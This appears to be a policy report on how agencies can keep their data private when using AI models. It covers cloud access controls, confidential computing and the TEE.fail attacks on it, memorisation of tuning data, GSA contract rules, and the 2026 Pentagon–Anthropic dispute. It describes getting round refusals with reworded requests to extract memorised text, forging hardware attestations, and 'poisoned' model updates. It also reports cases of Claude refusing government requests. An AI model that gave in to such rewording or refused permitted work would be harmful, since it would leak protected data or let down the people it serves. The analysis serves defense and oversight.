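The larger weakness is that the key protects data only while nobody is using it. During normal work the customer lets the service decrypt whatever it needs, which gives the service readable text. Microsoft's Customer Key covers stored email, Teams chats and interactions with its Copilot assistant. In its description of the product, Microsoft says the encryption "isn’t designed to block Microsoft personnel from accessing your data" and is meant to help customers meet rules about who controls the keys.

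Microsoft also has a stricter product, Double Key Encryption, for a customer's most sensitive files. Viewing a file requires two keys, and Microsoft holds only one. But Microsoft says Copilot cannot use these files, even when the user has one open. If the host cannot decrypt a document, neither can an AI system that runs on the host in the ordinary way. An agency that wants a model to summarise its documents therefore needs a machine that can process readable text without exposing it to the operator's staff.

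### Machines without an administrator login

Most servers have an administrator account that can reach everything on the machine. AWS says its Nitro servers have no such account. No person or system can log in to the host, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine or read its encrypted storage. Staff who maintain a server can use only a small set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that AWS has said the same protection covers data customers send to GPUs and other AI chips.

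This improves considerably on Lockbox because a careless approver cannot let anyone in. It should stop a curious or bribed engineer, or a hacker who has stolen an engineer's password. The agency still has to trust AWS as a company, since AWS designs the system and could presumably redesign it.

Much of the evidence for the claim also comes from AWS. In conference slides, AWS (2026) cites a 2023 review by the security firm NCC Group that affirmed all its claims about Nitro, and points out that its service terms make the access restrictions legally binding. Saidi, an AWS vice president, writes that the company plans to let third parties inspect the source code of the Nitro Isolation Engine, an important part of the system, along with mathematical proofs of how it behaves.

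Nitro also does not restrict people who have legitimate accounts on the virtual machine, such as the agency's administrators or the integrator's engineers. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* suggests using a specially built machine image to shut out the customer's own staff. In a government system that an integrator built and maintains, these account holders may pose a greater risk than AWS's staff.

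### Accounts that exclude the model developer

Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers models from several developers, is designed to keep those developers from reading customers' data. In each region, AWS's Bedrock team owns and runs a separate deployment account for each developer's models. After the developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into the account. According to AWS's *Data protection*, developers have no access to these accounts, so they cannot see customers' prompts, the model's answers or Bedrock's logs.

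The agency still depends on AWS, whose software handles every prompt in readable form and can save a copy. AWS describes Bedrock as having "zero operator access", but AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists exceptions. For most OpenAI models, an automated filter flags some traffic, which AWS keeps for up to 30 days and runs through further automated checks. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read the flagged part. AWS's *Data retention* lists the same storage period, and possible human review, for Fable 5.2. AWS does not pass any of this material to the developers.

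A server without an administrator login does not protect prompts that the service has stored for review, because nobody has to break into the machine's memory to read them.

The terms can also change quickly. For earlier models on Bedrock, customers' data stayed inside AWS, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, AWS told customers to switch on a setting that let it share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, because Anthropic required 30 days' retention and human review. AWS has since taken over the review and says it does not share content with developers today, even for customers who still have the old setting on. The separate accounts that kept Anthropic from taking data itself would not have stopped AWS from sending it.

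An agency can set data retention to zero and bar its own staff from changing the setting. Bedrock then rejects the agency's requests to the Fable models, Anthropic's most capable generally available models, unless AWS has granted it an exemption. Customers that qualify for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt until 31 December 2026. Other customers must allow data retention to use the Fable models.

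An official who hears that an agency uses "Claude on AWS" cannot tell which company may be reading flagged prompts, because Anthropic also sells a service called Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) says that Anthropic itself handles the data retained from that service.

### How confidential computing works

Vendors use the term "confidential computing" for different things. AWS defines it as special hardware and firmware that protect code and data from outside access during processing, which is broad enough to include Nitro. In the narrower sense, it means a trusted execution environment, which is a protected space that the processor creates. The operator's own software cannot read this space, and customers can verify what is running inside it.

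The main advantage of secure enclaves is that the customer no longer has to trust a single company. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that one party runs the chip, another secures it and a third controls the data. An agency could rent a machine from Microsoft and rely on Intel to keep Microsoft from reading its data.

Intel's version for cloud servers (TDX) and AMD's (SEV-SNP) both protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor never has, so an engineer who copies that memory gets ciphertext. The hardware should also detect host software that tries to alter the memory, but the operator can still switch the machine off.

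Protected memory would be of little use if the operator could load spying software into it at the start. The processor therefore takes a measurement, a hash fingerprint of the software it loads at launch. It puts the measurement in a signed report, called an attestation, whose signing key traces back to the chip's maker.

The agency checks the signature and compares the measurement with the one for the software it has approved. If the signature is valid and the measurements match, the agency's key server sends the key that unlocks its files. If the operator has changed the software, the measurements will differ and the key server will not send the key.

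Large models run mostly on GPUs, so this protection has to cover the GPU as well as the main processor. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of such machines, describes how NVIDIA's H100 and later chips provide this. In confidential mode, the GPU blocks the host from accessing its memory and produces its own attestation. It must be paired with a main processor that also supports confidential computing, because the chain of proof starts there. The chips encrypt data passing between the processor and the GPU, and Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU server also encrypted traffic between GPUs.

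A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. If the approved software writes every prompt to an unprotected log, the operator can read the log. Someone the agency trusts has to examine the code, and do so again after each update, because any change produces a new measurement. This adds work, but it also prevents a vendor from secretly replacing the software and still receiving the key.

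### One prompt on a protected machine

If the analyst sends the 40-page CUI report to a protected machine in the government cloud region, the steps are roughly as follows, though they vary by product.

1. The cloud operator starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory and measures the software as it loads.
2. The virtual machine asks the GPU for an attestation, checks that the GPU is in confidential mode, and sets up an encrypted link to it.
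3. The virtual machine creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key in protected memory and ties the public key to its attestation report.
4. The agency's software checks the signatures on the reports, the versions of the firmware and the measurement. If anything is wrong, the process stops and the analyst sees an error.
5. The analyst's computer uses the public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the prompt and the report. The operator's network carries them but cannot read them.
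6. Software inside the virtual machine decrypts the text, prepares it for the model and sends it over the encrypted link. The GPU decrypts it again and produces the summary.
7. The summary returns to the analyst's computer by the same route, still hidden from the operator.

The operator can still see much of the metadata, including when a request came in, roughly how large it was and how hard the machine worked. The model developer sees only what the approved software sends it.

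The agency in this example relies on the makers of the processor and the GPU, and on whoever examined the software. It also relies on its own computers, because an intruder who controls the analyst's laptop can read the report before the laptop encrypts it.

### The cost in speed

Encryption takes time, and agencies would probably leave it off if it took too much. Recent measurements of the delay vary widely. Chrapek and Copik tested NVIDIA's H100 chip at ETH Zurich (*Confidential LLM Inference*, 2025). Wang, Waqas and Smith tested the same chip at Mozilla with two small open models, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026). Asad and Grunseid used the newer B200.

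| Study | Chip | Loss of throughput | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and Copik | H100 | 4–8% | The loss shrinks with larger batches and inputs |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | 15.0% and 17.5% | The first word takes 21.8% and 27.8% longer to appear |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | About 1–3% when well configured, 30–40% with unmodified software | Training on eight chips is 10–13% slower |

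Wang and colleagues report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide the difference by the slower speed, with confidential computing on. The table gives the drop as a percentage of normal speed.

Most of the variation seems to come from software. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU's calculations run about as fast in confidential mode as without it, and that the delay comes when commands or data cross an encrypted link. Each command from the main processor to a single GPU took about 12 microseconds longer. One widely used program sent roughly 185 commands per step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to each step. In a synthetic test, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long when commands were sent one at a time, but only 4% longer when the program bundled them.

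Longer inputs usually reduce the relative performance penalty, because the chip spends more of its time calculating. *EnclaveX* (2026) found this on NVIDIA's H200 as well. But the way engineers divide a large model among several GPUs can reverse the pattern. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the penalty rose from 9% to 14.5% as the input grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, because the chips had to exchange more encrypted data.

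Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which makes software for this kind of system and so has an interest in a low figure. Still, they compared the two modes on the same machine and published the bad results with the good. An agency without specialist engineers should probably plan on numbers closer to Mozilla's. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point. They found that the larger of their two models reached its limit at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 normally.

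Neither study tested whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid assumed that it does, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a check on start-up software, turned off.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that defeated Intel's and AMD's protection on current servers (summarised in Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). They placed a device between the processor and its memory to observe the encrypted traffic. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system, but their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of around $170,000 for such a set-up.

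The processors encrypt memory in a repeatable way, so identical data can produce identical ciphertext, which an observer can learn to recognise. The researchers used this weakness to extract the secret key used to prove that an Intel machine is genuine, even though Intel's own checks rated the machine as fully up to date. They also recovered a signing key from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors.

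The stolen Intel key is the more serious problem, because its holder can sign a false attestation for a different computer. The researchers ran GPU workloads without protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check, partly by presenting a report from another machine. A dishonest operator could therefore extract a key from another server, without tampering with the one an agency had rented, and use it to convince the agency that an unprotected machine was safe.

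Intel and AMD both say that this attack falls outside what their technology is meant to stop. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel groups it with WireTap and Battering RAM, two previously published physical attacks on servers with an older type of memory, which it also considers out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that it does not plan any mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update could not fix the encryption on existing processors.

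Intel and AMD had excluded physical attacks from their promises well before 2025. The exclusion matters to an agency that buys confidential computing to avoid trusting the cloud operator, because the operator's own technicians have the easiest physical access to the servers.

Government data centres have some advantages against this attack. The Pentagon already requires locked enclosures or cleared buildings for its more sensitive cloud services, and an operator can bar the people who control the host software from the machine room, so that an attacker would need an accomplice. Chuang and colleagues also recommend that customers verify where a machine is, or accept attestations only from a list of processors in known secure places. That should be easier for an agency with a few approved data centres than for the cryptocurrency networks they tested, which anyone can join.

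Guards and locked doors would not stop every attack. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, lists a 2026 attack that used only software to extract a secret underlying the attestation keys of an older AMD server processor. An agency that accepts attestations from older chips may be relying on stolen keys.

### Hiding the weights from the host

A model developer has a similar problem protecting its weights to the one an agency has protecting its documents. On Bedrock, the developer hands its model to AWS, and the separate accounts don't hide the weights from AWS. On a computer that an agency owns, the agency's administrators could copy the weights. The armed guards who accompanied OpenAI's o3 to Los Alamos could protect the weights on the journey, but somebody then had to load them onto the laboratory's machine.

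With confidential computing, the developer can deliver the model's weights in encrypted form. The developer's key server releases the decryption key only to a protected virtual machine that has the right measurement and runs a program that uses the weights but never exports them. The agency or the cloud operator can then run the model without being able to copy it.

The agency and the developer would both check the same measurement. The agency wants to know that the program does not send out prompts, and the developer wants to know the same about the weights. They have to agree on one version of the program, and neither can change it without the other noticing.

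This arrangement has drawbacks for the agency. Its testers can ask the model questions, but they cannot inspect the weights directly for signs of tampering or hidden behaviour. The developer also gains some control access, because it could refuse to release the key the next time the machine restarts. On an air-gapped network, the virtual machine cannot contact the developer's key server. Somebody would have to put a key server inside the boundary, and the developer would have to trust the people who maintain it.

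The hardware attacks are also more worrying for a developer than for an agency, because an agency might lose the prompts that passed through one server, while the developer could lose the entire model. A timeline by Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists a 2024 attack called HyperTheft that extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory. A forged attestation could be even worse, since the developer's key server might send the key to an unprotected machine.

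Confidential computing makes it harder for a hacker who breaks in over the network, or for a single dishonest administrator, to steal the developer's model. It offers much less protection against a government copying a model that runs on its own computer, because the government controls both the building and the operating system, and TEE.fail required no other access.

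## Keeping government data out of model training

AWS can store an agency's prompts for 30 days and let its staff read the flagged ones without training a model on any of that text. Complaints that a vendor "uses our data" often confuse these practices with training. The phrase can mean that a company keeps logs, that its staff read some of them, that the developer trains its general model on them, or that someone tunes a separate copy of the model for the government. An agency may reasonably accept some of these uses and refuse others.

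| Practice | Where the government's text ends up | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping logs | The vendor's storage | The vendor deletes the logs and any backups |
| Human review | The vendor's storage, and a reviewer's memory or notes | Deletion removes the files but not what the reviewer remembers |
| Training the general model | Weights that other customers also use | The developer withdraws the model or retrains it without the text |
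| Tuning a government copy | Weights that only the government uses | The agency discards the copy and goes back to the untuned model |

Training on a customer's prompts normally requires a stored copy of them, so a system that retains nothing protects an agency better than a vendor's promise not to train. But the no-retention setting has to cover every copy. German warns that a document given to a commercial model may sit in a temporary cache that the provider can see.

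### How tuning puts a document into the weights

Tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of documents. This changes the model's weights, which answering a question does not. The software gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software measures the error, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. It then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It repeats this process throughout the documents, often in several passes.

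Suppose a secret report contains the sentence "The source meets his handler at the ferry terminal." Before tuning, the model might give "ferry" a probability of 1 in 500 at that point, an error of about 6.2. After tuning, the probability might be 1 in 2, an error of 0.7. Someone who typed the sentence up to that point would then have an even chance of getting "ferry" as the next word. An administrator cannot search the weights for the sentence and delete it, because the change is spread over a very large number of weights.

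US classification rules require people who restate or paraphrase classified information in a new document to carry over its classification. A model tuned on secret reports may restate them, so the agency should treat the tuned weights as secret, along with any backups and any smaller model trained on the tuned model's answers. The developer could not take any of these models back to its commercial network to improve its public product.

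Models vary considerably in how much training text they can repeat. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover published books from four commercial models by giving each one the opening of a book and asking it to continue. If a model refused, they sent altered versions of the request until one worked. They then kept asking for more text and measured how much of the book came back nearly word for word. For the first Harry Potter novel, they recovered 95.8% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied without altered requests, while GPT-4.1 eventually refused to continue.

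These figures probably overstate the risk for a single government report. The web has many copies and quotations of a famous novel, and repetition makes memorisation more likely. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support German's warning that the right prompt could reveal any file used in training. But an adversary rarely needs 96% of a document. One agent's name may be enough, and a model is more likely to memorise a name that appears in a hundred reports.

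An agency could measure the risk that a tuned model will reveal its training data before giving it to users. It could plant invented sentences in the training documents, each with a random nine-digit number, and check after training whether the model assigns the planted numbers a higher probability than other numbers. A clear difference would show that the model memorises details repeated as often as the planted sentences. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence, because a more skilful questioner might still extract some of the data.

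### What the contract rules cover

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to bar contractors from training publicly or commercially available AI on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. The memorandum does not apply to national security systems. Its wording would also allow a contractor to use the data to tune a copy of a model that only the government uses.

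The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs government-wide purchasing contracts, has since drafted a standard clause, 552.239-7001. It published a first draft on 6 March 2026 and a revision on 17 June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). According to PubKGroup, a publisher on government contracts, the June draft prohibited using government data for model training or commercial purposes. It also restricted access to the data and gave the government ownership of data and custom developments.

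GSA announced the final version of the clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October, according to Covington's *Inside Government Contracts*. GSA issued it as a class deviation, a departure from its acquisition regulation that works as policy until GSA rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers can choose whether to change existing contracts. The training ban most likely survived, since Will mentions no loosening of it among the revisions GSA made after the summer comments.

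The final clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of it. It does not cover a model that a contractor uses only on its internal systems, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). The March draft also covered AI that contractors used to perform a contract, according to Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors*. The narrower scope saves companies a lot of paperwork, but if a consultant pastes an agency's draft into the consultancy's own chatbot, the clause may not apply, and the agency would have to rely on its other rules for sensitive information.

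Human review of content was harder to settle. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that integrators cannot stop commercial AI providers from having people review content. The Coalition represents companies that sell to the government and would benefit from lighter obligations, but the problem is real. For example, an integrator that builds on Claude Fable 5.2 through Bedrock must normally accept AWS's review terms or choose another model.

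Will reports that the final text permits access by companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services, but "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. That clearly allows an engineer to open a log to repair a fault. It is less clear whether reading prompts to look for misuse is necessary to perform the contract or is something the developer does for its own reasons. According to Wiley, the clause overrides conflicting terms of service, but it does not by itself stop a provider's review system, so the contractor still has to negotiate with the provider.

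GSA's clause also covers metadata. It defines "government usage context" as records that exist because the government used the model and that, individually or together, reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its nonpublic activities. Records of a sudden rise in one unit's translation requests would probably qualify, even though FedRAMP's proposed definition of federal customer data excludes such telemetry. According to *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, had proposed a similar test in July and welcomed the definition. But the final clause excludes "technical system-level generated information" from the definition of data outputs, as Wiley notes, so contractors and agencies may well disagree about particular logs.

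PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called it unworkable to pass the clause's duties down to developers of open-weight models, who may never learn that an agency has downloaded their model. Nvidia argued that the duties should apply to whoever handles the data rather than whoever developed the model. Palantir asked GSA to withdraw the rule. GSA largely adopted Nvidia's approach, and the final duties pass only to subcontractors that handle government data.

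Enforcement will depend heavily on what the companies report, because an agency cannot tell from examining a new commercial model whether it was trained on the agency's prompts. A contractor must notify the government within 72 hours of a material violation, and must show compliance through its subcontracts, its subcontractors' attestations and its records of checking them. A signed attestation at least gives the agency grounds for a legal claim if it proves false.

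### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

The Pentagon has been considering letting AI companies train models on some classified material. MIT Technology Review, quoted in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, reported discussions about secure environments where companies could train military versions of their models. Models already answered questions about classified documents, but learning from those documents would be new. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes these as separate versions for military use, so the plan does not involve putting secrets into public ChatGPT or Grok.

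The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan to bring together a copy of a model and the classified data in accredited data centres, where the training would take place. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would need a security clearance to access it. The reports describe plans under discussion and do not specify who would own the trained model.

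Security clearances alone would not remove the increase in read access. Engineers who tune a model usually look at examples from the training set and compare the model's wrong answers with the documents. Under the plan, some of those engineers could be the developer's employees, whereas a developer that only delivers weights to a closed network need not see any documents. The Pentagon could reduce this exposure by having government staff prepare the data and check the answers, but it would need staff who know how to do this work.

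Tuning may teach a model military abbreviations, report formats and patterns across many documents that it would handle poorly if given only a few extracts. Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at CSIS, told German that the choice is "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that has absorbed enough information to be useful has absorbed too much.

### Two compartments and one clearance

Suppose an intelligence agency fine-tunes a model on two compartments, which are restricted sets of information within a classification level. One holds reports on Iraq and the other holds reports from agents in China. An analyst with a top secret clearance has access to the Iraq compartment but no need to know what is in the other. The model could reveal the China reports to this analyst even if the system is air-gapped, because it was trained on both compartments.

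The agency could train the model to refuse questions about China, and this would probably stop a casual question. It would be less reliable against a patient insider. In the book experiment, altered requests got around Claude's refusals and extracted most of the novel. The analyst might also receive Chinese material without asking for it. If she asks whether an Iraqi company is a reliable supplier, the model might say no, based only on evidence from an agent in China. The answer would carry no marking to show this, and if she put it in a report, a secret from one compartment would enter the files of the other.

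A safe rule is to let people use the model only if they have access to everything in its training data. This could make the model almost useless. If 400 analysts have access to the Iraq compartment, 150 to the China compartment and 30 to both, only those 30 could use a model trained on both.

An agency can also tune a separate copy of the model for each compartment. Engineers can save storage by using adapters, which are small sets of numbers that the software adds to the original weights when it loads a model. A table of weights with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns holds about 67 million numbers. A common method represents the change to that table as the product of two thin tables, one 8,192 by 16 and the other 16 by 8,192, which together hold 262,144 numbers, about 0.4% of the original. The agency keeps the original weights unchanged and loads, for example, an adapter tuned on Iraq material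 only for people with access to that material.

Adapters work well for one compartment at a time. The agency could load several together for an analyst with access to multiple compartments, but they may interfere with one another because nobody trained them as a set. Training an adapter for every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten compartments have 1,023 combinations.

The agency could also keep secrets out of the model's weights and have the model retrieve them from separate document libraries. German notes that such systems can discard the question and answer when the session ends. The software can record which documents it fetched, which gives the analyst a basis for marking the report. If the agency later withdraws a document, it can remove that document from the library without retraining the model.

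Retrieval depends on accurate labels, though. Lee's *Before You Can Ask the Question, You Have to Own the Data* describes a 2026 panel of specialists from the US national laboratories, whose archives contain decades of inconsistently labelled or unlabelled files. The specialists proposed keeping the archive separate from the model, with a checking layer between them, but that layer cannot enforce a restriction that nobody recorded. Lee works for a contractor that could benefit from such projects, but the advice to audit the labels before buying AI systems still seems sensible. Tuning needs the same labels, since somebody must decide which documents may go into which copy of the model.

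Most agencies would probably do best to tune a model only on material that every intended user may see, such as abbreviations and report formats, and to have it retrieve the rest from a document library. Search tools can leak data too, but an agency can correct a library's permissions much more easily than it can remove a fact from a model.

### Ownership of the tuned weights

A tuned model combines the developer's original weights with changes that came from the government's documents. The June draft of the GSA clause gave custom developments to the government but protected a contractor's existing "Background Data", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause extends that protection to proprietary material that predates the contract or that the contractor developed independently of it. Under these terms, the government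 might own the changes while the developer owns the model they modify. The changes can easily be stored separately as an adapter, but an adapter is useless without the original model, so a government that owns only the changes would still need the developer's permission to run the tuned model.

At the national laboratories, one laboratory may supply the data, a company may run the computers and a government office may pay. Lee reports that current frameworks do not settle who controls the resulting model or what happens to it if the partnership changes. The panel's question concerned models tuned on several laboratories' classified data, so even two government bodies could disagree on these points.

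On 30 June 2026, Palantir and Nvidia announced a service for agencies that uses Nvidia's Nemotron open models on air-gapped systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies can train the models on their own data, keep refining them during use, and own the resulting models, including the weights.

Both this offer and the Pentagon's plan would put classified or sensitive information into weights on isolated machines. But Nvidia already publishes the Nemotron models, so it has no secret original weights to protect and no need to send staff to guard them. The offer also makes ownership clear, while reports of the Pentagon's plan do not. In exchange, the agency gives up the closed models from OpenAI and others, and has to check that Nemotron is good enough for the work.

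Palantir could still have considerable access. Mitchell reports that Palantir plans to build custom models for government work, and its software manages permissions, isolation and audit records. If Palantir's engineers prepare the training data, they may see it even though Nvidia never does. An agency that owns the weights can move its model to another integrator's software, but it would have to rebuild the model's connections to its files and permissions, and clear the new integrator's engineers for whatever the model had learned.

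## Whether a vendor can change or switch off a delivered model

An agency that needs a developer's permission to run a model may also worry that the developer could withdraw that permission in the middle of a job. There are three ways a developer might control a model it has already delivered.

A vendor could log in to the running model to change a setting, or send a command that stops the software. Either would need some connection to the machine. The vendor could also refuse to supply the next version, or supply one that behaves differently. The agency would still have its old copy, but that copy would become outdated. Finally, the vendor could train behaviour into the model before delivery, such as a refusal to help with certain tasks. It would then need no connection, because the refusal is in the weights.

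Each form of vendor control requires a different defence. An air gap prevents the developer from changing or switching off the running model, but it does not remove a refusal built into the model before delivery. Testing can reveal such a refusal, and a second supplier helps if the developer withholds the next version.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued in two federal courts over whether a vendor can change or switch off a model it has delivered. The court record is probably the best public evidence of what a vendor can do to a model on a classified network.

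### The contract dispute

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national security customers, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in force when the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and when it signed an agreement in July 2025 to pay the company up to $200 million.

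That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law did not account for AI. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause, and the company refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a separate court.

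### The Pentagon's memorandum

The technical case against Anthropic was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who was also negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its red lines. He warned of "backdoors", meaning hidden ways into a system, and of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

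Michael also wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". In a later declaration he traced this claim to a meeting on 4 December 2025, where he said Anthropic's leaders stated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. The district court described the statement as an offer to permit exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

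Both descriptions could fit the same conversation. If a contract bars a use and only the company can waive the bar, an officer who needs a waiver in the middle of the night has to phone the company. A commander could reasonably find that unacceptable. But the control would be contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its answer on a model already running on the Pentagon's network.

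### What Anthropic can do to a running model

According to the evidence before the district court, Anthropic's part in a Pentagon deployment ends when it hands the model to the department or a prime contractor. After that, the company cannot access, alter or shut down the model, or see the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov includes a limited monitor, but Anthropic cannot see its scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

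This evidence came from two Anthropic executives, Jared Kaplan and Thiyagu Ramasamy, whose company had an interest in the outcome. But the government, which controls the networks and could have asked its own engineers to contradict them, offered no evidence that they were wrong. In one brief, it even relied on Ramasamy's description of the Pentagon's testing.

The government's position also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His declaration a week later dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later told the court that real-time access "is not DoW's true concern". This change is more persuasive than Anthropic's own assurances because the Pentagon had strong reason to present any evidence it had of a remote switch.

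Michael's worry about drift is also hard to reconcile with a delivered model, whose weights do not change with use. The same prompt can produce different answers because the software usually chooses each word partly at random, but the probabilities stay the same from month to month.

The answers may still get worse. The integrator might rewrite the hidden instructions, or the document library might fill up with old reports. The model may also lack information about recent changes, such as a new ship or commander. None of these problems would come from Anthropic accessing the network.

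The court's finding covers only Anthropic, the developer. Amazon's cloud hosted Claude and Palantir's software used it, but the court had no reason to decide what either company could do. Either may have had far more control over the running system than Anthropic did, since a cloud operator can stop the machines and an integrator can cut off the model's access to files.

The finding also depends on how the developer delivers the model. A developer that keeps the key to encrypted weights can block a restart, and a licence file with an expiry date could have the same effect even without a connection. An agency that wants the independence described in the Anthropic case should check that it can restart the model indefinitely without the developer's help.

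### How the Pentagon tests a new version

Anthropic updates Claude by training a new model that completely replaces the old one, rather than by patching the deployed model. The Pentagon decides when to install the replacement, so it has a chance to examine every change.

According to evidence before the district court, both the cloud operators and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before officials approve it for use. This includes security testing and separate evaluations of the model's behaviour. Testers give the model prompts that resemble real tasks, including the department's planned uses, and compare its answers with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise the evaluations, though it responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests.

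Testing of this kind should be good at finding ordinary refusals, because a model that refuses usually does so openly, though behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden is harder to find. Suppose a new version refuses one in 1,000 of an office's normal requests. A test with 3,000 prompts drawn at random from the same work would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one refusal. The testers could then ask for a different version or keep the old one.

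The government later argued that because AI models are opaque, Anthropic could supply a "poisoned" update whose faults would be hard to detect. The court found that the government had produced no evidence that its existing tests would miss such faults. The Pentagon had said it was auditing its installed Anthropic technology for malicious changes, but it did not claim to have found any.

That was enough for Anthropic to win the point in court, because the government had to justify its decision. An official deciding whether to install a new model would need positive evidence that the tests catch sabotage, for example from an exercise in which one team plants a fault and another tries to find it.

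### The power to withhold the next version

If a developer refuses to supply a new model, the agency can keep running the old one. The harm from the refusal depends on how badly the agency needs an upgrade. An office that uses a model to sort routine correspondence might manage with the same version for two years, while a cyber defence unit might fall behind in months.

The Pentagon's 30-day target for new models has made it more exposed to this kind of pressure, because it needs a steady supply from developers. If an agency updates less often, developers have fewer opportunities to change the agency's tools.

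Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". The judges answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through the training of each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). This answer is reasonable for a department that wants frequent upgrades, but it is a less convincing reason to remove a version the department has already tested and installed.

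An agency can limit its dependence on a vendor by keeping an approved older version of the model and securing a contractual right to use it after the relationship ends. It can also keep another developer's model ready. The second option costs more because staff have to test both models and keep both connected to the same files, but the agency won't have to rebuild everything after a dispute.

In 2026 the government ended its relationship with Anthropic. The district court found that the Pentagon had identified no reason to believe Anthropic had tried to interfere with its operations or planned to do so. This is reassuring about Anthropic's conduct up to then, but an agency planning for a future dispute still has to consider what a developer could do.

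### Why the appeals court sided with the Pentagon

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, D.C. Circuit, 2026). The majority relied mainly on behaviour that Anthropic trains into Claude, not on any ability of the company to reach a running copy.

Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a "constitution", a set of general principles that includes respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority noted that such restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion". It added that a dispute over an overseas military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

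In the California case, the government repeatedly cited a 2025 episode in which Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the CDC's work. The district court found no evidence that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or was unhappy with the solution.

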